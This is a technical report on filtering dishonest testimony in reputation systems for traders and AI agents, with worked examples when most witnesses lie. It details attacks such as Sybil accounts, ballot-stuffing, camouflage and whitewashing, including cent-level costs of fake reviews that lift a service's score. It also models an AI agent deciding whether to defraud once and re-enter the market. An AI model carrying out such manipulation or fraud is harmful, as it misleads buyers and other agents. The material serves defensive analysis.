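# Filtering biased testimony in reputation systems when most witnesses are malicious

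## How agents judge strangers from other agents' reports

A reputation system collects reports of how sellers, services or software agents have behaved and uses them to estimate how they will behave next. Auction sites such as eBay brought the idea to the web, where strangers trade across borders and a lawsuit often costs more than the goods. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of independent programs that deal with one another, have long worked on the same problem. The people and programs that write the reports may gain by lying, and much of the research is about how to handle false reports.

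Suppose an AI agent needs current freight prices and finds a service that sells them for a cent per query. Such purchases are now common. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected records of 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 over x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request as it makes it. The payments went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers, and the median was $0.01. Anyone can list a service on x402 under any description. The agent has never used this one, so it looks for feedback from others, perhaps in a registry built on ERC-8004, an open standard for recording the identities of AI agents and feedback about them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found over 150,000 feedback records in such registries on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Suppose the agent finds ten reports on the freight service,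 each about one purchase, of which nine are good and one is bad.

The agent that has to decide is the evaluator, and the freight service is the provider. An agent that reports on a provider is a witness, and its report is testimony. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) instead uses "truster" and "trustee" for the evaluator and provider, while papers about marketplaces tend to use "buyer", "seller" and "advisor". The same agent can be an evaluator in one transaction and a witness in a later one. An evaluator's direct evidence is its own record of dealings with the provider, and in this case it has none.

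### From ten reports to one number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derived the score on which much of the later work builds. Every purchase counts as a success or a failure, and p is the provider's unknown long-run rate of success. Before reading any reports, the evaluator regards all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If ten reports then describe nine successes and one failure, each value of p gets a weight proportional to p^9 × (1 − p), because the probability that a provider with rate p produces those results is proportional to that quantity. The score is the average of p under those weights. The integral of p^9 × (1 − p) from 0 to 1 is 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110, and the integral of p^10 × (1 − p) is 1/11 − 1/12 = 1/132. Dividing 1/132 by 1/110 gives a score of 10/12, or about 0.83.

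The same calculation for any counts gives the beta score, named after the beta distribution that the weights form:

beta score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A provider without any reports gets 0.5. The ten reports yield 0.83 rather than the raw share of 0.9, because the formula pulls estimates based on few reports towards 0.5. With 90 good reports and 10 bad, the score rises to 0.89, and the standard deviation of p, which measures how unsure the evaluator should be, falls from about 0.10 to 0.03. The score alone doesn't show this difference in certainty. A provider with two good reports out of two scores 0.75 and one with fifty out of a hundred scores 0.5, but the evaluator knows far more about the second provider.

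To pool testimony from several witnesses, the evaluator adds up their good counts and bad counts separately and applies the formula to the totals. Jøsang and Ismail require the reports to be independent, so that no experience is counted twice. Honest witnesses can violate this condition by repeating hearsay, and someone who writes seven of the ten reports under seven names violates it much more severely.

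### Adding the evaluator's own experience

Once the evaluator has used the service a few times, it has two scores, one from direct evidence and one from testimony. Most models take a weighted average:

overall score = γ × direct score + (1 − γ) × testimony score

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Among the models that fix γ in advance, according to Yu and colleagues' survey, most choose 0.5. The survey also describes a rule that lets γ grow with experience. The evaluator picks an error it can tolerate, ε, and a level of confidence, ϑ, and computes the number of dealings it needs:

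N = ln(2 / (1 − ϑ)) / (2ε²)

It then sets γ to its number of dealings so far divided by N, up to a maximum of 1. Estimating the success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires an N of 185.

If the agent buys freight prices twice and gets wrong figures both times, its direct score is 1/4. With γ at 0.5, the overall score falls from 0.83 to 0.54, and the agent would probably switch providers. Under the growing rule, γ is only 2/185, so the score barely changes. The rule keeps an evaluator from overreacting to two bad purchases, but it also keeps the evaluator dependent on strangers for most of the period in which it could be cheated. The survey also points out that once γ reaches 1, the evaluator ignores testimony permanently, which is sensible only if the provider never changes.

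Testimony therefore matters most at the start, before an evaluator has much direct evidence. The survey cites experiments by Barber and Kim in which direct evidence served an evaluator best over the long run, while testimony gave an accurate picture sooner. These experiments left out biased reports. *Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems* bases the choice between the two on how many chances the evaluator has to gain experience, how quickly providers change, how accurate the testimony is, and what it costs. If a service charges one cent per query, 185 trial purchases cost $1.85, and an agent with enough time might make them. An agent can't do this with a provider that handles one large order a year.

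*Filtering trust opinions through reinforcement learning* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual steps. The evaluator records its own dealings, asks witnesses for testimony when that record is too thin, screens the testimony, combines the two sources and chooses a provider. The paper calls a witness's reliability its credibility. Screening is the hard step because a false report can look exactly like a true one.

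### Mistakes, tastes and lies

An honest report can still mislead. The witness may have blamed the freight service for a fault in the witness's own network, or bought from the service last year, before it changed its data source. Jøsang and Ismail discount old reports with a forgetting factor, which reduces a report's weight as newer ones arrive. Witnesses also use different scales. Xiong and colleagues examined 19 feedback records labeled "review" on the Ethereum blockchain and found a median value of 4, with the middle half of the values running from 4 to 86. Some witnesses had evidently rated out of 5 and others out of 100. An evaluator that expects scores out of 100 will treat a favorable 4 out of 5 as a very poor rating.

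Honest witnesses can also want different things or have hired the agent for different tasks. Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, give the example of a witness who cares about the condition of the goods and an evaluator who cares whether they arrive on time. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *AgentReputation*, argue that competence at one kind of work does not reliably carry over to another, so a witness who hired an AI agent to fix bugs and one who hired it for a security audit may contradict each other even if both tell the truth.

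Independent mistakes tend to cancel out as reports accumulate. Differences of taste persist, but they are usually stable, and an evaluator that knows the witness can allow for them. Deliberately false reports are meant to produce a particular score, so each one pushes the score in the same direction. The evaluator can't see the motive, though. In Regan and colleagues' example, a witness that reports being pleased with late deliveries may be expressing its taste or trying to deceive, and its reports would be the same either way.

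The literature has settled names for the main ways of lying. They often occur together.

| Attack | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot-stuffing | Witnesses give a provider false praise | Friends of the freight service report purchases that went well and never took place |
| Bad-mouthing | Witnesses give a provider false criticism | A rival reports wrong prices that the service never sent |
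| Collusion | Witnesses agree on which false reports to give | Five sellers praise one another and run down a sixth |
| Sybil attack | One party poses as many witnesses | The owner of the service opens seven accounts and files a good report from each |
| Camouflage | A witness reports truthfully until it has credibility, then lies | A witness rates fifty services correctly and then recommends a fraud |
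| Whitewashing | A discredited party drops its identity and returns under a new one | The service closes its account at a score of 0.25 and reopens as a newcomer at 0.5 |

In an early case on eBay, three men offered a fake painting for $135,805. Jøsang and Ismail recount that two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and by making honest sales beforehand. The buyer grew suspicious and the sale fell through.

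In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use "Sybil attack" for any market in which dishonest raters outnumber honest ones. This report uses the term only for one party acting under many names, because a majority of liars can also be separate parties who each have a reason to lie.

The whitewashing example follows from the beta score. Two good reports and eight bad ones give 3/12, or 0.25, and an empty record gives 0.5, so every provider below 0.5 gains by starting again. A witness also gains if its credibility has fallen below a newcomer's. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on older work about cheap pseudonyms, including a 2001 paper by Friedman and Resnick, and models the decision of an AI agent that can cheat once and re-enter the market. Honesty is more profitable as long as the income the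 agent expects from its good name, plus the cost of re-entry, exceeds what it can take in a single fraud. A cheap new identity removes much of the re-entry cost. A strong reputation also brings in larger orders, which increase the amount the agent can take in one fraud.

### Drop, discount or correct

Suppose the evaluator now suspects seven of the nine good reports on the freight service, which scores 0.83 without screening. It can drop the seven, which leaves two good reports and one bad and a score of 3/5, or 0.60. It can discount them by giving each a fraction of its normal weight. At a weight of 0.2, the seven count as 1.4 good reports, and the score is 4.4/6.4, or 0.69. If it has learned that these seven witnesses always report the opposite of what they saw, it can correct their reports by counting them as bad. That gives two good reports and eight bad, and a score of 0.25.

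Correcting biased reports takes the most knowledge. Regan and colleagues illustrate it with an evaluator that has bought from one seller ten times and received the goods on time nine times. A witness files nine unfavourable ratings of that seller and one favourable. The evaluator concludes that this witness tends to rate punctual sellers unfavourably, so when the witness gives nine favourable ratings to a seller the evaluator has never tried, it infers that the seller is usually late. The inference needs a witness with consistent habits and a provider that both parties know. It would fail badly with accounts that the freight service's owner opened to praise the service. Those accounts file good reports whether the service works or not, so their reports carry no information about its quality and should get zero weight. Reversing them would punish a provider that may be decent.

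### When most witnesses lie

In the example, seven of the ten witnesses report falsely. This report studies such dishonest majorities, in which more than half of the witnesses give false reports. Yu and colleagues' survey includes the reliability of most testimony in its list of the field's simplifying assumptions, which a model needs in order to run but which researchers can give up. Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, makes it a separate requirement that a reputation system cope when most testimony is unreliable, and gives a small example. Four witnesses each rate a dishonest seller once, and three of them lie. The pooled beta score is 4/6, well above the neutral score of 1/2, so the seller appears trustworthy. A filter that treats the majority's view as correct would not remove the false ratings.

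The majority that matters is the one among the witnesses for the provider being judged. A market can be mostly honest even if the owner of one service has paid nearly everyone who wrote about it. Dishonest witnesses can easily become the majority when a provider has few reports. The rated agents in Xiong and colleagues' data had on average 2.0 feedback records each on Ethereum, 4.3 on the Base blockchain and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, so a handful of invented witnesses is typically enough to outnumber the real ones. A liar doesn't always need many accounts, because the beta score adds up reports, and on Base a single reviewer had filed as many as 1,181 about the same agent. A cap on the number of reports per witness stops this but pushes liars to open more accounts.

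A witness can leave feedback in an ERC-8004 registry without a deposit, registration or earlier dealings with the agent it rates. The registry refuses ratings from an agent's own owner or operator, but the owner can get round this by putting a little money into a new wallet and rating from there. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of one report at $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, so the seven false reports on the freight service would cost about 39 cents or 2 cents, plus the small expense of setting up the wallets. Xiong and colleagues also flagged more than half of the reviewers on each of the three blockchains as probably coordinated.

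Counting payments instead of opinions does not solve this by itself. Ramji and colleagues point out that an owner can climb a ranking by sales by sending money in circles between its own wallets, paying only the transaction fees. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that when a buying agent turns a public score directly into a decision to pay, nothing in the reputation mechanism caps the amount it puts at risk. In Xiong and colleagues' sample, the median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, some 259 times the cost of the one report that was typically enough to lift an agent's average rating above 90 out of 100.

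## How filters built on the majority opinion work, and how they fail

A majority filter drops or down-weights testimony that differs from what most witnesses say. An evaluator without direct evidence can compare a report only with other reports, so the approach is an obvious one, and it persists. The documentation of Openfabric, an AI platform, describes a filter on beta scores that excludes unfair evaluations, on the grounds that they often diverge statistically from honest ones. This divergence shows that two groups disagree, and a majority filter treats the smaller group as the one that is lying.

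### The Whitby filter

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added the best-known filter of this kind to the beta reputation system in 2004. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, describes it as a loop:

1. Pool the reports of all remaining witnesses and compute the provider's beta score.
2. For each witness, take the beta distribution given by that witness's own counts and find its q and 1 − q quantiles, the values of p that have a share q and a share 1 − q of the probability below them.
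3. Drop every witness whose two quantiles do not enclose the pooled score.
4. Pool what is left and repeat until a round drops nobody.

Suppose ten witnesses have each had ten interactions with a provider that succeeds 90% of the time, and q = 0.01. Honest witnesses report 9 good and 1 bad, and liars report 0 good and 10 bad. An honest witness's counts give a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 2, for which the probability that p lies below x is 11x^10 − 10x^11. This reaches 0.01 at x = 0.530 and 0.99 at x = 0.986. For a liar, the parameters are 1 and 11 and the probability is 1 − (1 − x)^11, which reaches 0.01 at x = 0.001 and 0.99 at x = 0.342. The filter therefore keeps the honest witnesses if the pooled score is between 0.530 and 0.986, and the liars if it is between 0.001 and 0.342.

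With seven honest witnesses and three liars, there are 63 good reports and 37 bad, so the score is 64/102, or 0.63. This is inside the honest range and above the liars' range, so the filter drops the three liars. The second round has 63 good reports and 7 bad, for a score of 64/72, or 0.89. All seven remaining witnesses pass, so the filter stops with a score close to the true rate of 0.9.

With three honest witnesses and seven liars, the pool holds 27 good and 73 bad, and the score is 28/102, or 0.27. This time the score is inside the liars' range and below the honest one, so the filter drops the three honest witnesses. That leaves 0 good and 70 bad, for a score of 1/72, or 0.014, and every liar passes the second round. Filtering raises the error from 0.63 in the plain pool to 0.89. If the alternative is a provider with a correct score of 0.20, the evaluator chooses the better provider using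 the plain pool but the worse one after filtering.

Between these two cases, the filter rejects all ten witnesses. The pooled score is 0.45 with five liars and 0.36 with six, and both values fall in the gap between 0.342 and 0.530, where every witness fails the test. The provider's score therefore returns to 0.5, the same as a newcomer's.

In 2008, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen found the same thing in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, using a simulated marketplace with 90 buyers and six sellers, where the share of dishonest buyers ran from 20% to 80%. With half the buyers dishonest, the filter told liars from honest buyers about as well as chance, and with a dishonest majority it did much worse. In a 120-day run at 50%, the filter missed almost no liars, but the share of honest buyers it labelled dishonest kept rising towards 100%, so it was ending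 up with an empty pool, as in the example.

### Settings and sample sizes that break it sooner

The example makes the filter look slightly better than it is, because ten interactions per witness and q = 0.01 give wide ranges. If q is 0.1, an honest witness's range starts at about 0.69. The pooled score with three liars is 0.63, so the filter drops every witness, even though 70% of them are honest. The same happens at q = 0.01 if each witness has 100 interactions in the same proportions, since the honest range then starts at about 0.81. The filter can therefore get worse as honest witnesses gather more evidence.

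Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when only 20% of buyers were dishonest. The filter began to drop honest buyers after 20 to 40 days, and it dropped more of them when buyers filed more ratings. If a seller has 500 good reports and none bad, its score is 501/502, or 0.998. An honest witness with one good report has an upper quantile of 0.995, and one with three good reports has 0.9975. Both values are below the seller's score, so the filter drops both witnesses, although they agree with everyone else that the seller is good.

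Liars can exploit the dependence on sample size. Zhang simulated attackers who opened a new account each day and filed one false rating from it. An account with a single rating has a very wide distribution, so the pooled score rarely falls outside it, while honest buyers with long records have narrow distributions. After some time the filter was more likely to drop the honest buyers than the throwaway accounts, even though the attackers were a minority of the buyers.

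The freight service from the previous section has nine good reports and one bad, each from a different witness. A single good report has quantiles of 0.1 and 0.995, and a single bad report has 0.005 and 0.9. The pooled score of 0.83 lies within both ranges, so every witness passes, including the seven false accounts. If the owner adds nine more false reports, the score rises to 19/21, or 0.905. This is just above the bad report's upper quantile of 0.9, so the filter drops the one honest complaint and the score rises to 19/20, or 0.95. At the median cost of a report on the Base blockchain, the nine added reports cost about 2.4 cents.

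A minority of liars can also get past the filter by lying less. If the three liars in the ten-witness example report 5 good and 5 bad instead of 0 and 10, the pooled score is 0.77, which falls within their range. The filter keeps all ten witnesses, and the provider's score is about 0.12 lower than it would be with a fully honest pool.

Anyone implementing the filter should check the direction of the test. Yu and colleagues describe it in reverse, testing each testimony against the quantiles of the pooled distribution. That distribution is narrow because it combines a lot of evidence. With seven honest witnesses out of ten, its upper quantile is about 0.74, while an honest witness's score is 10/12, or 0.83. The reversed test would drop all ten witnesses.

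### Clusters, medians and weights

Dellarocas proposed an earlier filter in 2000 to counter ballot-stuffing. It finds buyers whose tastes resemble the evaluator's, splits their ratings of a provider into a high cluster and a low cluster, and discards the high one. Unlike a majority rule, it keeps the ratings of three honest witnesses who report poor service even when seven accomplices report perfect service. But it doesn't protect against bad-mouthing, because a single very low rating that forms its own cluster becomes the only rating that counts. Dellarocas meant to prevent bad-mouthing separately, by hiding the parties' identities from each other so that a liar could not pick out a victim. Even when there are no liars, the filter discards the honest ratings in the high cluster.

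Later versions choose which testimonies to use based on the size of the clusters. Yu and colleagues describe one that picks out the extremely positive and the extremely negative testimonies in two rounds of clustering. If either group forms a clear majority, the method uses that group. Otherwise, it discards both and uses the rest. This treats praise and criticism alike, but if a majority of witnesses are liars who agree with each other, the method now uses their cluster. iCLUB, which clusters reports around the evaluator's own ratings, has the same weakness when the evaluator has too few ratings to compare.

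Statisticians measure this weakness by a rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of false inputs that can drive the result to any value. A single false input can do this to an ordinary average on an unlimited scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of ten witnesses can move the average by at most a tenth, so plain pooling gets worse gradually as false witnesses are added.

The standard remedy is the median, the middle value when the witnesses' scores are in order. If fewer than half the witnesses lie, at least one honest score is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it, so the median stays within the range of honest scores. Liars who make up more than half the witnesses can choose the median by all reporting the same score. A trimmed mean removes the k lowest and k highest scores and averages the rest, which protects against up to k liars. Some scores must remain to be averaged,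 so k must be less than half the number of witnesses.

Iterative reweighting keeps every report but gives less weight to witnesses who are far from the consensus. The version by de Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, starts with equal weights and computes each provider's score as a weighted average. It then updates the weights:

distance of a witness = average of (witness's score for a provider − provider's current score)², over all providers the witness rated

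weight of a witness = c − distance

Here c is a constant large enough to keep the weights from going negative, and a smaller c penalizes outliers more. The procedure computes new scores from the new weights and repeats both steps until the scores settle. De Kerchove and Van Dooren sketch a proof that the scores settle on the same values whatever the starting point.

A test of reweighting used 100,000 film ratings by 943 people and added 237 artificial raters, who made up a fifth of all raters. When the artificial raters gave the lowest rating to every film except one favorite, the films' scores moved by a total of 638 points under plain averaging and 267 under reweighting. When they rated at random, the totals were 259 and 182. These are useful gains, but the test covers only a modest minority of naive attackers.

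The table applies all these rules to the ten-witness example. Honest witnesses score the provider 0.9 and liars score it 0. The trimmed mean removes three scores at each end, and c is 0.81, the largest squared distance possible here.

| Liars among ten | Plain pooling | Whitby filter | Median | Trimmed mean | Iterative reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
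| 4 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Iterative reweighting has an exact solution. If h is the share of honest witnesses, the final score is 0.9 × (3h − 1) when h is between one third and two thirds, 0.9 above that range, and 0 below it. The formula distinguishes the honest group only by its size, so if the two groups swapped sizes, they would also swap influence over the score. The majority cluster and the Whitby filter also distinguish the groups only by size, which is why none of the three methods can have a breakdown point above one half. A more general proof covers every rule that uses reports alone. Some of these methods fail well before that point, as the Whitby filter does with longer records.

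Camouflage weakens iterative reweighting even when liars are few, because a witness's distance is averaged over everything it has rated. A liar with 49 accurate ratings and one false one has a fiftieth of the distance of a constant liar, so it keeps almost its full weight. Three such liars among ten would leave the target's score at about 0.63, as if there were no filter. De Kerchove and Van Dooren recognized this attack, but argued that the liars would have to outnumber the target's honest raters to change its score significantly, and that a check for coordinated ratings could then catch them. In this example, however, a minority of three lowers the score by 0.27.

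### When the majority is right

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a mathematical basis for trusting the majority. Suppose each of n people answers a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with the same probability p. As n grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 if p is above one half, and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

To apply this to witnesses, let the question be whether a provider is good. A share h of witnesses is honest, an honest witness judges correctly with probability a, and a liar reports the opposite of its own judgment. A randomly chosen witness is then right with probability

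p = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) = 1/2 + (2h − 1)(a − 1/2)

If honest witnesses are right more than half the time and malicious ones report the opposite of what they observe, a random report is more likely to be right than wrong exactly when most witnesses are honest. Suppose honest witnesses are right 90% of the time and reports are independent. If 70% of witnesses are honest, a single report is right with probability 0.66, a majority of eleven with probability 0.87, and a majority of 101 with probability above 0.999. If 30% are honest, these probabilities fall to 0.34, 0.13 and below 0.001. So when most witnesses are malicious, collecting more testimony makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong answer.

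The argument holds only if most witnesses are honest, their errors are independent, and they are reporting on the same service that the evaluator will get. Ballot-stuffing and bad-mouthing break the first condition once enough witnesses take part. Camouflage also breaks it but is harder to notice, because most witnesses can lie about the provider being judged while telling the truth about nearly everything else.

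Collusion and Sybil attacks make witnesses' reports less independent, and hearsay among honest witnesses does the same to a lesser degree. A fair count would treat the seven accounts controlled by the freight service's owner as one opinion against three others. A witness that whitewashes, by rejoining under a new identity, also gets an extra vote if its old reports remain in the pool.

The condition about the same service fails when a provider changes, when it treats customers differently, or when customers want different things. It also fails when a provider whitewashes its record by changing its name, because the service is the same but its bad reports stay attached to the old name. Suppose the three "liars" in the ten-witness example are honest customers in a region where the service never works. The Whitby filter would drop their accurate reports and show a new customer in that region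 a score of 0.89.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports a pre-registered online experiment on how differences in taste affect ratings. When consumers had the same tastes, ratings raised their earnings by matching them with better products. When tastes differed, pooled ratings left average earnings unchanged, even without dishonest raters, and shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favor.

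When the conditions hold, majority filters work even for an evaluator that has never bought anything. In their 2008 simulations, Zhang and colleagues compared the Whitby filter with TRAVOS, a model that judges witnesses by the evaluator's own purchases. With 30% of buyers dishonest, the Whitby filter did much better over the first ten days, because TRAVOS had almost no purchases to learn from. It fell behind TRAVOS only after about 30 days, when the problem with accumulated ratings set in. For a newcomer to a market with a solid honest majority, I would expect few good alternatives to use fewer resources than a median or a carefully tuned filter, since these need no history and no knowledge of who the witnesses are.

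### How many witnesses to ask

If the evaluator knows roughly how many liars there are, it can work out how many witnesses to consult. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, derived the number for a population of N agents, of whom l are liars who always invert their ratings. The evaluator asks q agents at random whether each provider is a high or a low performer, and picks at random among the providers that most of them rate high. It chooses the smallest q for which honest agents form a majority of the sample with probability at least g:

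sum over i from ⌊q/2⌋ + 1 to q of C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q) ≥ g

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 40 agents and g = 0.95, the formula gives nine witnesses if there are 10 liars, 25 if there are 16, and 39 if there are 19. With 20 liars no sample size is enough. With 30 liars, a single random witness is honest a quarter of the time, but a sample of nine has an honest majority only about 3% of the time, so consulting more witnesses does active harm.

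Sen and Sajja simulated 40 agents, of which 4 to 20 were liars. With the guarantee set at 95%, the average performance of the chosen providers held steady until there were about 16 liars and then declined. They describe a gradual decline until liars become a majority, but their simulations stopped at exactly half, so the failure beyond that point is a prediction from the formula. The method also needs the number of liars as an input. When the simulated agents underestimated it, they asked too few witnesses and chose worse providers.

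### Cairn

The simulations above are 14 to 24 years old, but the limit they showed still applies. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where AI agents look up and rate data sources, tools and other agents. Cairn has no outlier filter, so it pools all ratings and relies on caution about thin evidence and on forgetting.

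A rating in Cairn has a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w of at most 1, which expresses how strong the evidence is. The system keeps two running totals for each provider, α and β, which both start at 1. A new rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. Between ratings, whatever either total has gained above 1 decays with a half-life of three days. To produce a score, Cairn computes

mean = α / (α + β)

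n = α + β − 2

confidence = n / (n + 3)

composite = confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 1/2

If the ten reports on the freight service arrive together at full weight, the mean is 0.83, the confidence is 0.77 and the composite is 0.76. Three days later, without new ratings, the composite falls to 0.68. A single rating of 0 for an unknown provider lowers its composite only from 0.5 to 0.458, so one malicious report has little effect. The formula has no such protection against many malicious reports, which raise the confidence just as honest ones do.

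Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule on simulated agents that call on one another and then rate the results. They raised the constant in the confidence formula from 3 to 5 and ran each setting with 100 random seeds. When ratings were truthful, the final scores of agents that sometimes failed differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average. They then added slanderers, which rate every other agent 0. While slanderers were a minority, the system flagged almost no honest agents as bad, but as they approached half of the population, it flagged nearly all honest agents. The system also detected cliques of colluders, which rate each other 1 and everyone else 0, while they were a minority, but detection collapsed once they were no longer a minority.

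The cut-off probably explains why the collapse is abrupt even though plain pooling degraded slowly in the table. If a share f of an honest agent's ratings are slander, its mean rating is close to 1 − f, which falls steadily as f grows. But a yes-or-no judgment with a threshold of 0.5 changes only when f passes one half, and then it changes for all honest agents at about the same time. An operator who watches only the list of flagged agents would see little wrong until shortly before the collapse, even though the scores would have been falling all along.

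Another failure in the simulation occurred without false ratings. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn detected agents that always answer wrongly. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that are bad with the share of bad agents that are flagged, and equals 1 when both are 100%. When agents chose whom to call at random, F1 was 1.00. When they chose in proportion to reputation, it was 0.94. When they called only agents with a composite of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, it fell to 0.07.

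The strict rule cut off the traffic that would have produced the evidence. Under Cairn's normal settings, an agent with ten fresh ratings of 0 has a composite of 0.18. After twelve days without a call, its composite recovers to 0.48 with a confidence of 0.17, so it looks almost like an untried agent. Calling agents in proportion to their reputation avoids most of this, because low-rated agents still get an occasional request, but some of those requests will fail.

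## What reports alone cannot settle

The filters in the previous section choose between groups of witnesses by size, so they fail once the liars form the larger group. If an evaluator has only reports to go on and the liars can coordinate, every possible rule is provably wrong in some situation.

### Two worlds with the same reports

Ten witnesses say whether the freight service is good or bad. Witnesses 1 to 3 say it is good, and witnesses 4 to 10 say it is bad. Two different worlds could produce these reports:

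- The service is good, witnesses 1 to 3 are honest, and the other seven are lying.
- The service is bad, witnesses 4 to 10 are honest, and the other three are lying.

A rule that uses only the reports gets the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the rule answers "good" with probability r whether the service is good or bad, it errs with probability 1 − r when the service is good and r when it is bad. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and a coin flip that ignores the reports does no worse. Giving a score instead doesn't help either. If a good service succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 20%, any single score is off by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases.

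*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that vote on the answer to a question, where some voters follow an instruction to back the same wrong answer. The theorem covers rules that use only the final answers and treat all voters and all answers alike. No such rule can be right more than half the time whenever a minority of voters are corrupted and also right at least half the time when a bare majority are. For example, if six of ten voters give the true answer and four give a false one, the rule must choose the six voters' answer more than half the time to meet the first condition. If the two answers are swapped, the rule still chooses the six voters' answer more than half the time, because it treats answers alike. That answer is now false, so the rule fails the second condition. Any protection against a lying majority therefore reduces protection against a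 lying minority.

Good rules exist when liars are few enough. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) compares rules by their worst-case loss relative to someone who knows which experts are truthful and combines their reports perfectly. The trimmed mean from the previous section is the best rule, but only when the adversaries' share is below a bound that depends on what the experts know. The worst-case loss depends on this share, not on the number of adversaries, so consulting more experts from the same mix doesn't reduce it.

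### What happens without each premise

The argument holds only if the liars agree on a false answer. On a yes-or-no question they agree automatically, because there is only one false answer, but on a ten-point scale they have to coordinate. Suppose the three honest witnesses all give the service a 9, and each of the seven liars picks one of the other nine scores at random. With probability 0.70, no false score gets three or more liars, so the honest minority is the largest group in agreement. On a hundred-point scale, the probability is above 0.99. An evaluator that takes the most common answer would therefore usually be right.

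A reputation system can make accidental agreement less likely by asking witnesses for details, such as the exact price the service returned for a certain route. But liars can agree without communicating. Seven rivals who each want to ruin the service will probably all give it a 1, while honest witnesses may give it different scores because their experiences differ.

The argument also holds only if nothing besides the reports suggests which group of witnesses is more honest. If witness 2 has given the evaluator accurate reports before, the two worlds are no longer equally plausible. Any feature that honest witnesses have and liars can't copy would have the same effect. Account age is a poor choice because a liar can wait or buy an old account.

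Knowing the number of liars is not always enough to find the truth. If exactly seven of the ten witnesses lie, and liars always deny the truth, the evaluator can believe the minority. But liars who know this will sometimes tell the truth. Suppose the service is bad. The three honest witnesses and four of the liars say so, while the other three liars praise it. The reports are three good and seven bad, the same split a good service would get if all seven liars denied the truth, so an evaluator that believes the minority picks a bad service.

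Finally, the evaluator must have no information besides the reports, and a single purchase provides some. If purchases from good sellers succeed 90% of the time and those from bad sellers 20%, one success multiplies the odds that a seller is good by 4.5, and three in a row multiply them by about 91.

### The prior decides

A Bayesian evaluator can still compute a probability that the service is good, but the number comes almost entirely from what it believed beforehand. Let g be the prior probability that the service is good, and m the prior probability that seven of the ten witnesses lie rather than three. Assume that these are the only two possibilities, that the number of liars doesn't depend on whether the service is good, and that liars always deny the truth. After three good reports and seven bad ones,

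P(good) = g × m / (g × m + (1 − g) × (1 − m))

If g is 1/2, the probability that the service is good is m. An evaluator that expects lying majorities in 10% of cases should therefore give the service a 10% chance of being good, and one that expects them in 60% of cases should give it 60% and side with the minority. If 80% of the services in the market are good and m is 0.3, the probability is 0.63, so the minority is again more likely to be right. These probabilities stay the same if 300 witnesses say good and 700 say bad, as long as the only possibilities are 300 or 700 liars.

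So an evaluator that trusts the majority is implicitly assuming something about m. It can't estimate m from more reports, because all the reports in the market could be the reverse of the truth in the same way. It has to compare reports with outcomes. If it has bought from 50 providers and the majority of witnesses were wrong about 30 of them, the beta formula gives m = 31/52, or about 0.60. That estimate applies to the next provider only if liars are about as likely to target it as they were to target the previous ones.

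### A short list that contains the truth

The two-worlds argument rules out a single reliable answer, but the evaluator still knows that the truth is one of two candidates. This doesn't help with one yes-or-no question, which has only two possible answers, but it is valuable when each witness reports on many providers.

Suppose 100 witnesses each label the same 20 providers good or bad, and at least a fraction α = 0.2 of the witnesses are honest. Assume for now that honest witnesses make no mistakes, so at least 20 witnesses submit the true list of labels. The evaluator keeps every list that at least 20 witnesses submitted. This narrows about a million possible lists (2^20) to at most 100/20 = 5, one of which is the true list. If exactly 20 witnesses are honest, the 80 liars can bring the total to five by splitting into four groups of 20 that each submit a different false list. If all 80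 submit the same false list, only two lists remain, but the false one has four times as much support as the true one.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, showed that something similar works when honest reports are noisy. The method is called list-decodable learning, because the output is a short list of candidates with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. To apply it here, treat each witness's scores for d providers as a point in d-dimensional space. The honest points scatter around the true scores, and σ is the size of that scatter (the root-mean-square deviation) in the direction where it is largest. The other points can be anywhere, and the liars may choose them after seeing the honest ones. For any ε up to 1/2, there is an algorithm that guarantees

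number of candidates ≤ 1 / ((1 − ε)α)

distance from the truth to the nearest candidate ≤ C × σ × √(ln(2/α) / (αε))

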